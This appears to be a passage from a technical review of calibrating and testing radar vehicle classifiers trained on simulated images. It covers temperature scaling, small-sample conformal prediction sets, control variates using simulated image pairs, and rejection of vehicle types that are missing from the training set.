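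In *WildFusion* (2024), however, which identifies individual animals in photographs, isotonic regression did better than a Platt-style logistic curve when labels were few, and gains levelled off after about 200 samples. But the study used calibration to combine several similarity scores, and judged it by how often the system identified the right animal, not by how closely confidence matched accuracy.

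In *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, smooth corrections tended to outperform ones that sort predictions into bins. Corrections with many parameters can also work if they are kept from overfitting. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for this purpose and reports substantial gains over the usual versions. With 50 measured radar images, though, a single temperature is the sensible first choice. A reliability diagram for each predicted type can then show whether the classifier is still overconfident on some types and underconfident on others.

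### Prediction sets from a small sample

A 90% prediction set requires at least nine calibration images, and a 95% set requires at least 19. If the developer wants 95% coverage for each of ten types separately, they need at least 19 images of each type, or 190 in all.

Meeting the minimum doesn't make the coverage reliable. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, but the developer draws only one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, work with the distribution of coverage across those possible sets. If the cut-off is the value in position $m$ of $n$, and no values are tied, the realised coverage follows a beta distribution:

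$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(m,\; n-m+1)$$

The standard deviation of this distribution measures how much coverage varies between calibration samples. For a 90% target, it gives the following.

| Calibration images | Position of cut-off | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 90.0% | 9.0 points |
| 20 | 19th | 90.5% | 6.3 points |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 4.1 points |
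| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 451st | 90.0% | 1.3 points |

With 100 images, there is about a 5.5% chance that the real coverage is below 85%. The risk is easiest to see with 19 images and a 95% target, where the cut-off is the largest of the 19 values. Coverage then falls below 90% if all 19 come from the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%.

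Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee about the one predictor that the developer has. By the formula above, a developer with 100 images who wants at least 95% certainty of reaching 90% coverage should take the 96th value instead of the 91st, which makes the lists of vehicles longer.

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a coverage test adds its own sampling error to this. With 100 calibration images and 100 test images, each set contributes a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A method that is working correctly could therefore produce a result of 84%.

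### Using simulated pairs to sharpen a test

Testers can use simulated images to make a small measured test more precise without assuming that the images are realistic. In this technique, called control variates, the tester pairs each labelled measured image with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle and runs the classifier on both.

Suppose the classifier is right on 75% of 100 measured images and on 90% of their simulated partners. On 10,000 other simulated images with the same mix of vehicles and views, it is right on 86%. The 100 pairs were apparently a little easier than average, so 75% is probably too high. The corrected estimate is

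$$\hat{a} = \bar{F}_{\text{pairs}} - \beta\,(\bar{G}_{\text{pairs}} - \bar{G}_{\text{extra}})$$

where $F$ is the result on a measured image, $G$ the result on a simulated one, and $\beta$ a number estimated from the pairs. With $\beta = 0.5$, the estimate is 73%. If the simulator is useless, the results in each pair are unrelated, $\beta$ is close to zero and the estimate stays near 75%.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the gain for the best choice of $\beta$. With $n$ pairs, $k$ extra simulated images and a correlation $\rho$ between $F$ and $G$,

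$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{a}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

When simulated images are plentiful, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, so 100 measured images give the same variance as about 530 would without the simulated ones. A correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%, so 100 measured images are equivalent to 133.

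In their two tests on real machines, the gain in precision depended heavily on that correlation. The self-driving car test used a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. The correlation for the car's closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995, and 138 pairs with 781 extra simulations gave as precise an average as 807 real drives. For a walking robot, the correlation between simulated and real tracking errors was 0.07, and the variance hardly changed. Fitting a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the robot's commands raised the correlation to 0.62. But the fitting used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the final variance was only about 6% lower than from the 200 real tests alone.

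A target classifier trained on simulated images may be closer to the walking robot. In the invented example from earlier, the classifier was right on 97% of simulated images and 60% of measured ones. Even if every simulated image it got wrong had a measured partner it also got wrong, the correlation between the two results would be at most 0.22, which would cut the variance by less than 5%. When a classifier is nearly always right on simulated images, its results on them give almost no information about which measured images are hard. Instead of recording right or wrong, the tester could record the probability the classifier gives to the simulated vehicle's true type, which may vary more usefully.

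The method estimates averages, such as accuracy or the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't give ECE directly. It also assumes that the pairs and the extra simulations have the same mix of conditions as the images the classifier will eventually be used on. SAMPLE already has the pairs, and anyone with its test images could measure the correlation.

### Prediction sets that combine measured and simulated images

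*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated or generated images to improve prediction sets when there are few real calibration images. Pooling the real and simulated images would lose the coverage guarantee if the two kinds differed. The method instead maps each real image's value to a nearby simulated value, within a window where the real value would probably fall if both kinds had the same distribution.

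In practice, the developer finds the cut-off from the large simulated set, then checks whether it lies within a range set by the measured values. The developer uses the cut-off as it is if it lies within the range, and otherwise moves it to the nearer end.

With 15 measured images, a 90% target and the paper's settings, the cut-off lies between the 13th and 15th smallest measured values. Average coverage is 13/16 (81%) at the 13th value and 15/16 (94%) at the 15th, so it stays within that range however bad the simulation is. This requires the measured images to be exchangeable with the images the classifier will be used on.

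Bashari and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 30 classes, with 15 real photographs and 1,000 generated ones for each class. They repeated the test 100 times with different random samples. The table gives coverage for a class that the generator reproduced poorly (Siberian husky) and one it reproduced well (lighter). The average number of classes in the set is in brackets.

| Class and target | Real only | Generated only | Combined |
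|---|---|---|---|
| Husky, 95% | 100% (30) | 56.7% (2.3) | 94.1% (4.2) |
| Husky, 90% | 94.1% (4.0) | 44.4% (1.5) | 80.4% (2.4) |
| Lighter, 95% | 100% (30) | 95.2% (3.9) | 96.8% (5.8) |
| Lighter, 90% | 94.2% (5.4) | 90.4% (3.2) | 89.6% (3.9) |

The husky results show that relying on generated images alone is risky, since sets meant to contain the true class 90% of the time did so only 44% of the time. The combined method closed most of that gap, but its coverage was still almost 10 points below the target, at the bottom of its guaranteed range.

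At the 95% target, most of the combined method's large advantage over using real images alone, which gave sets of all 30 classes, comes from accepting a guarantee of 94% instead of 95%. A developer could get the same 94% guarantee without generated images by using the largest of the 15 real values as the cut-off. The ordinary method does this at the 90% target, where its husky sets covered 94.1% with 4.0 classes, almost the same as the combined method's at 95%. The generated images helped more with the lighter at the 90% target, where they brought coverage closer to the target and reduced the sets from 5.4 classes to 3.9.

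Bashari and colleagues also used real photographs of 100 other classes as the extra images. The radar equivalent would be to use measured images of older vehicles when only 15 images of a new one exist. With a 98% target, the husky sets averaged 6.3 classes, or 5.2 when the method used only the 20 classes whose values were most similar. A follow-up, *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025), extends the approach to controlling other error rates. It uses one result from the real data alone and another from the real and synthetic data pooled.

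For radar, the method's value depends on whether the simulated images give a cut-off close to the right one. The spacecraft results suggest they often won't, because cut-offs from simulated images gave coverage far below most of the target levels. In that case, the measured images would set the cut-off, and the simulated ones would mostly pull it to the low end of its range.

### When the next deployment differs

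All these methods assume that the measured sample is typical of the images the classifier will be used on. If the sample comes from one summer exercise and the next flight is over snow, a temperature fitted on that sample may be wrong again. For prediction sets, *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that coverage need not follow the beta distribution once the data have shifted, so the standard deviations in the table above no longer describe the risk. Collecting more images from the same exercise would make the correction more precise only for that exercise.

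Khan and Misri measured how much less a correction helps after such a move, using questions from seven collections. Average ECE was 14.3 points without correction, 7.3 when calibration and test questions came from the same mix of collections, and 9.9 when they fitted the temperatures on six collections and tested on the seventh. They repeated the comparison on 33 versions of the network. The correction helped 31 in the mixed test but only 21 when a whole collection was held out.

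A developer with measured images from several flights can run the same check by holding out one flight at a time. If the images all come from one flight, or all show one T-72, there is no second flight or tank to hold out. The networks trained on a single measured T-72 were much less accurate on other T-72s, so a temperature fitted on more images of the first tank would probably leave them overconfident about the others.

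A small new sample can also show whether an old correction still holds. Suppose an analyst labels 50 images from the new site, and the classifier's average confidence on them is 80%. If the classifier is still calibrated and the images are independent, its accuracy on them should be within about 11 points of 80% about 95% of the time. An accuracy of 60% would be strong evidence that the correction has failed, and the analyst could then use the same 50 labels to fit a new temperature. An accuracy of 74% would not settle whether the correction still holds.

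## Vehicle types the classifier was never trained on

The corrections described so far assume that every vehicle in the measured images is of a type the classifier was trained on. A real site may also contain other vehicles, such as a newly built tank or a civilian truck. Radar researchers call these vehicles "out-of-library confusers".

### Why the probabilities leave no room for an eleventh type

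Softmax probabilities add up to 100%, so a classifier with ten types divides 100% among those ten, even if the image shows an eleventh. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, point out that such a classifier has no output for "none of the known classes". Raising the temperature only moves the probabilities towards 10% each.

Calibration over the ten types doesn't solve this. For an image $x$,

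$$P(\text{T-72} \mid x) = P(\text{known} \mid x) \times P(\text{T-72} \mid x, \text{known})$$

where "known" means that the vehicle is one of the ten types. The classifier estimates only the second factor. If that factor is 87%, but half of the vehicles that produce such an image are unknown, the chance of a T-72 is about 44%.

Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 700 vehicles of known types with an average confidence of 95% and gets 665 right. If it also labels 100 vehicles of unknown types with high confidence, all 100 labels are wrong, and accuracy falls to 665 out of 800, or 83%. The drop depends on the proportion of unknown vehicles, which is why Sandia's older identifier needed the ratio of targets to confusers.

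An ordinary prediction set also fails on vehicle types the classifier was never trained on, because it can't contain them. If a tenth of the vehicles are of unknown types, sets that include the true type for 90% of known vehicles include it for only 81% of all vehicles. Chakravarthy and colleagues designed their radar prediction sets for streams that include unknown types.

A classifier can be highly confident about a vehicle type it was never trained on, although developers often hope its confidence will be low. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* that standard training gives a radar classifier no guidance about new types. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the consequence with a network that learns only to separate cars from trucks.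 It has no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from either, so a dog that shares a few features with trucks can get a high truck score.

One study tested 14 photograph classifiers with four scores based on the network's outputs, including its confidence. With a threshold that accepted 95% of images from known classes, the classifiers also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from unknown classes. An unknown tank that resembles a T-72 is probably harder to reject than most of those images.

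### Known vehicles that look unfamiliar

To reject unknown vehicles, a system needs a score for how much an image differs from the training images. Training on simulated images makes this harder, because every measured image differs from them, whichever vehicle it shows. A measured image of a T-72 may therefore score as high as one of a tank missing from the training set, even if the network was trained on simulated T-72s.

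*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that neural networks can very easily tell real photographs of big cats and bears from generated ones, even when people can't. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that every detector of unknown classes it tested also reacted to distorted photographs of known classes. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), detection methods that were nearly perfect on a standard test did much worse when the test included altered images of known classes.

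A system should accept altered images of the classes it was trained on. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) gives the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog. The same applies to a T-72 in a measured image. A system whose score mainly reflects the difference between simulated and measured images would reject both the T-72 and an unknown tank.

The opposite error could occur when a developer has measured training images for only some types. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found a similar effect with viewing angles, using measured radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Accuracy was 22.4% when no type had training images within 45 degrees of the test elevation. When most types had training images at the test elevation, accuracy on the few without them fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned most images of those few to types that had them.

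If measured images work the same way, adding them to the training set for eight of ten types could make the classifier more likely to label real images of the other two as one of the eight. Nobody appears to have tested this with simulated images, but a developer could check for it by reporting accuracy separately for the types without measured training images.

### Rejecting vehicles by the size of their features

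In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues left some vehicle types out of training and tested whether networks trained only on simulated images could recognise measured images of those types as unknown. The methods that had raised accuracy on SAMPLE also made the networks nearly 10% more effective at this than baseline methods.

In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio later asked whether many networks trained on simulated images could make up for a lack of measured images. They added other MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE and trained the networks to name ten types and reject three others, which served as examples of unknown vehicles. The remaining types appeared only in the test.

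Flynn and colleagues trained six groups of 25 networks. One group was trained on simulated images alone, and the other five had 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 measured images added to their training data. The networks within each group differed only in their random starting weights. They tested the networks on all the measured images left over from training.

Each network turns an image into 128 features just before its last layer. Their overall size is

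$$\lVert F \rVert = \sqrt{F_1^2 + F_2^2 + \dots + F_{128}^2}$$

The last layer computes each type's raw score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. When the features are near zero, the image contributes almost nothing to any score, so small features suggest that the network has found little evidence for any known type. Dhamija and colleagues noticed that images from unknown classes often produce smaller features, and they designed a training loss called Objectosphere to increase the difference.

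For known types, this loss starts from the ordinary log loss. For sample unknowns, it uses a version that is smallest when all ten probabilities are equal. It then adds a penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, that depends on the size of the features:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \max(50 - \lVert F \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{for a known type} \\ \lVert F \rVert^2 & \text{for a sample unknown} \end{cases}$$

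Flynn and colleagues chose 50 as the feature size above which a known vehicle gets no penalty. A known vehicle with a feature size of 30 gets a penalty of 400, while a sample unknown of the same size gets 900. Training therefore pushes the feature sizes of known vehicles above 50 and those of sample unknowns towards zero. In use, the system averages the feature size over its networks and rejects any vehicle whose average is below a threshold.

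### The area under the ROC curve

A higher threshold rejects more unknown vehicles but also more known ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of unknown vehicles rejected against the share of known vehicles rejected, for every possible threshold. The area under it (AUROC) has a simple meaning:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(\lVert F \rVert_{\text{unknown}} < \lVert F \rVert_{\text{known}}\bigr)$$

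This is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown vehicle has a smaller feature size than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counted as half. An uninformative score gives 0.5, and a score that perfectly separates known from unknown vehicles gives 1.

Like average precision, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A high AUROC therefore shows that a good threshold may exist, but not that the developer has found it.

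### 25 networks or 250 measured images

Flynn and colleagues combined the 25 networks in two ways. The simpler method averages their outputs. The other, "weighted model calibration", trains a small additional network on those outputs. Despite its name, it doesn't fit confidence to accuracy, and the paper doesn't report calibration error.

The paper gives exact figures for 0 and 250 measured images and only plots the results for the four amounts in between. A single network improved most with the first measured images and progressively less with later ones. In the table, overall accuracy takes unknown vehicles and the threshold into account, while accuracy on known types does not.

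| Measured images | Networks | AUROC | Accuracy on known types | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.823 | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 0 | 25, averaged | 0.797 | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 0 | 25, additional network | 0.813 | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| 250 | 1 | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 250 | 25, averaged | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| 250 | 25, additional network | 0.951 | 91.8% | 76.3% |

Training more networks did not make up for the lack of measured data. The average of 25 networks trained only on simulated images did worse than one network trained with 250 measured images, both at naming known vehicles and at rejecting unknown ones. Its AUROC was also lower than that of the single simulation-trained network, despite the paper's statement that averaging raised AUROC at every amount of measured data. The single network may have scored well by chance. With 250 measured images, averaging raised AUROC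 from 0.912 to 0.952.

Even an AUROC of 0.952 leaves many errors. If the feature sizes of known and unknown vehicles followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 5% of known vehicles would catch about 76% of unknown ones. At an AUROC of 0.912 it would catch 61%, and at 0.797 only 32%. In the actual test, the averaged networks classified many unknown vehicles as one of two known types. This is a large part of why overall accuracy was 74%, compared with 92% on known types.

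Part of the gain from measured images may have come from training on examples of unknown vehicles. SAMPLE has simulated images of only ten vehicle types, and the images that Lewis and colleagues added from MSTAR are measured. If those ten were the known types, the networks trained without measured images may have had no examples of unknown vehicles. The other networks would then have learned from the measured images both what real images look like and what an unknown vehicle looks like. The paper doesn't separate these effects.

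The Objectosphere loss may also lower accuracy on measured images. When Li and colleagues trained a photograph classifier to be uncertain about sample unknowns, its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%. For a network trained on simulated images, measured images of known vehicles are altered images of known classes. Flynn and colleagues didn't train any networks with the ordinary loss, so their results don't show whether Objectosphere contributed to the low accuracy of networks trained without measured images.

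A network can often identify the vehicle type in an MSTAR image from the background alone. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel-wide image, which removed the vehicle, and a network trained and tested on the rest still classified the vehicle type correctly 73.3% of the time. A rejection test built on MSTAR could therefore partly measure whether the network recognises the ground. At a new site, a network that relies on the background might reject a familiar tank because the soil is unfamiliar.

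### Unfamiliar images that the network classifies correctly

A developer might also use an unfamiliarity score to find images that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues tested this on SAMPLE in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They trained 50 networks on simulated images with strong random noise added, then compared the features of each test image with those of a reference set of noisy simulated images. They flagged a test image as an outlier if its distance to the nearest reference image exceeded a threshold, which they set to flag 1% of the reference images.

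The table gives the range over the four networks that they studied in detail.

| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, 14–17° elevation | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, 30° elevation, two types | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The networks flagged clean simulated images as outliers more often than measured ones, but classified the simulated images more accurately. At 30 degrees, the network that flagged the most images was also the most accurate. Across the 50 networks, the correlation between accuracy and the share of images left unflagged was 0.36 on the measured images at 14 to 17 degrees and not statistically significant on the other three sets. Rainey and colleagues conclude that outlier detection is not a good proxy for accuracy.

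The flags carried some information about whether a network had classified a measured image correctly. The most accurate of the four networks was right on 92% of the images it left unflagged and 78% of those it flagged. For the least accurate, the figures were 76% and 52%. But rejecting every flagged image would have discarded 432 of the most accurate network's 1,345 measured images, about 336 of which it had classified correctly.

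The rejection threshold didn't carry over from simulated to measured radar images. It was meant to flag 1% of images but flagged 16% to 32% of measured images of known vehicles. The rate for a new sensor could be higher, because Rainey and colleagues chose the amount of noise using some of the same measured images.

The study's only images from unknown classes were pure random noise and photographs of small household objects, and the detector flagged all of them. These are much easier to detect than an unfamiliar tank, and the study did not include any unknown military vehicles.

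### Setting and checking the threshold

A threshold fitted on simulated images can fail on measured ones even when the score helps separate known vehicles from unknown ones. As an invented example, suppose feature sizes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5. They average 50 for known vehicles in simulated images, 42 for known vehicles in measured images and 35 for unknown vehicles in measured images.

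| Threshold set on | Threshold | Known vehicles rejected (measured) | Unknown vehicles rejected (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated known vehicles | 41.8 | 48% | 91% |
| Measured known vehicles | 33.8 | 5% | 40% |

The developer intended both thresholds to reject 5% of known vehicles. With the threshold set on simulated images, the system rejects nearly half of the known vehicles and sends them to the analyst. With the threshold set on measured images, it fails to reject 60% of unknown vehicles.

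The choice of test images matters just as much. In this example, AUROC is 0.84 when the images of both known and unknown vehicles are measured. It would be 0.98 if the images of known vehicles were simulated and those of unknown vehicles were measured, because the difference between simulated and measured images would also raise the score.

The developer can set the threshold with a few measured images of known vehicles, using the same ranking argument as for prediction sets. If the system rejects any vehicle whose feature size is below the smallest of 19 measured values, a new known vehicle has at most a 1 in 20 chance of rejection. This requires the new image to be exchangeable with the 19, so images of a single tank are not enough.

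Those 19 images don't show how many unknown vehicles the threshold rejects. Measuring that requires measured images of unknown vehicles, preferably of several types, with some types used to choose the threshold and others to test it. Flynn and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the share of unknown vehicles rejected minus the share of known ones rejected. They probably chose it on the test images, since their unknown types appeared nowhere else. That would make the overall accuracies in their table slightly too high.

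The types also need to resemble the unknown vehicles the system will encounter. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unknown" class. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Similarly, a test with unknown trucks gives little evidence of whether the system will reject an unknown tank.

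Some unknown vehicles will pass any practical threshold, and their effect on the reliability of the confidence scores depends on how common they are. Suppose a system rejects 5% of known vehicles and 76% of unknown ones, and its confidence on the known vehicles it accepts is calibrated and averages 90%. If a tenth of all vehicles are unknown, they make up about 3% of those accepted. If half are unknown, they make up about 20%, and accuracy on the accepted vehicles falls to about 72%. If the unknown vehicles also get 90% confidence on average, the system is then overconfident by about 18 points, even though its confidence is calibrated for the known types.
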